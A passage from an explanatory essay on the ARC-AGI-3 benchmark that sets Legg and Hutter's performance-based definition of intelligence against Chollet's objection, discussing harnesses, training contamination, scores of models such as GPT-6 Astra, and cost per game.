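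A language model that loses its reasoning is in much the same position as Dobrev's agent on its way to the fridge. Replaying its whole history to recover a decision would take a lot of computation, so the model has to work the game out again from its notes. This probably explains why GPT-6 Astra's standard score rose from 38.6 to 62.7 percent when ARC Prize raised its reasoning effort from medium to the maximum. With the adapter, its scores at the same settings were all between 98.4 and 99.9 percent.

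The standard set-up is useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. But Legg and Hutter's definition allows a policy to use the full history, so the adapter scores are closer to what that definition would measure.

The images may also have contributed to the low scores in the first months. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text. On these versions, Google's Gemini averaged 29 steps per level and people averaged 47, while the medians were 24 and 23. The comparison is rough because some of the puzzles are spatial and don't translate exactly. The foundation holds that perception was never the obstacle, since the same models could solve some of the original games with the right additional software.

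### Chollet's objection to measuring performance

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that performance alone can't measure intelligence. A developer who understands a task can build the solution into a program, and one with enough training data can train the program to do it. In both cases, the program's score doesn't show how well it would handle a new task. Chollet therefore wants a measure to control for built-in knowledge and experience.

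His own measure is also a weighted average over tasks, but the score for each task is roughly

difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Difficulty is the share of the shortest solution that the training situations don't already supply. What an agent starts with and what it gets from practice are also shares of the solution's length, and the measure divides difficulty by their sum. Suppose two agents both learn to solve a task with a difficulty of 0.6. One began with 10 percent of the solution and got another 20 percent from practice, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other began with 70 percent and got 30 percent from practice, so it scores 0.6 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.6. A test of performance would rank them equal. No program can compute this measure either, because the lengths are Kolmogorov complexities.

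The ARC-AGI-3 score, like Υ, depends only on what an agent does, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't calculate these quantities. Its controls are in the choice of games, which are new and hidden and require only knowledge that people already have. The official ranking is for models that nobody has specially prepared for the games.

### A reply from Legg and Hutter's side

Legg and Hutter could answer that a broad enough average already solves the problem. Knowledge of one hidden game can add at most 1/55, or 1.8 percentage points, to the total. To do well in all 55, an agent must either have knowledge that applies to games its developers have never seen or learn quickly, and quick learning is what Chollet wants to measure. Slow learners lose reward in any case. On this view, whatever an agent knows at the start is part of the agent.

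The results for GPT-6 Astra support the reply. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, in games that the foundation had kept hidden. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and tracked the game's state in its own shorthand. It had never seen these games, so it must have learned most of their rules while playing.

But the hidden games all have the same kind of grid and the same few controls, so a developer could prepare a model for the whole type. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, in which the test-taker infers a rule from pairs of colored grids. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as plain numbers, with no mention of the test. Its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the color code those tests use. A model can't infer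 that code from the numbers, so it must have seen such tasks in training.

Additional software, called a harness, is another way to gain skill. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the history of play and then plan with it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33 to 95.35 percent. The second figure is somewhat inflated because they reran every game below 80 percent at a higher setting and kept the better result, but rerunning a few games can't account for most of a gain that large.

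The foundation hired researchers to write harnesses with three public games in mind and then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0 on bp35. The foundation concludes that gains on familiar games don't carry over to new ones. Its example is more mixed, since tr87 wasn't one of the three games either. The Duke harness also lets the model search the record of its past actions with code, so part of the gain may come from better memory rather than the researchers' knowledge of the games.

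*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that combines preparation before a game with learning during it. An open model tests guesses about the rules with short series of actions, and writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files. The system doesn't train the model's weights on the test games. Its best entry scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, using a single graphics card for nine hours. But Frieder adapted the software to this competition, and one of the selected entries used weights further trained with reinforcement learning.

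Chollet's objection therefore holds for anyone who wants to know how much of a score comes from preparation. Hidden games show that an agent can learn their rules quickly, but not how much training made it a quick learner. Dividing by experience, as Chollet proposes, would require records of the training data, which companies rarely publish. Experience would also be hard to measure for people, since an adult brings decades of it to the test. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but not proof of artificial general intelligence, and says the key question is how robust the model's ability to build such rules is.

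The score also leaves out cost. GPT-6 Astra's run, which scored 99.9 percent, cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. The people in the trials received about $14 per game, plus $5 for each one they solved. Goertzel had suggested a second measure that accounts for an agent's use of computing resources. People might still be ahead on such a measure, although falling prices could change that quickly.

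The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to release in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas. It says that it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and that this gap moves as AI improves. Each new version therefore gives its weight to worlds where people still have an advantage, so a lower score on the next test won't mean that a model has become less intelligent.
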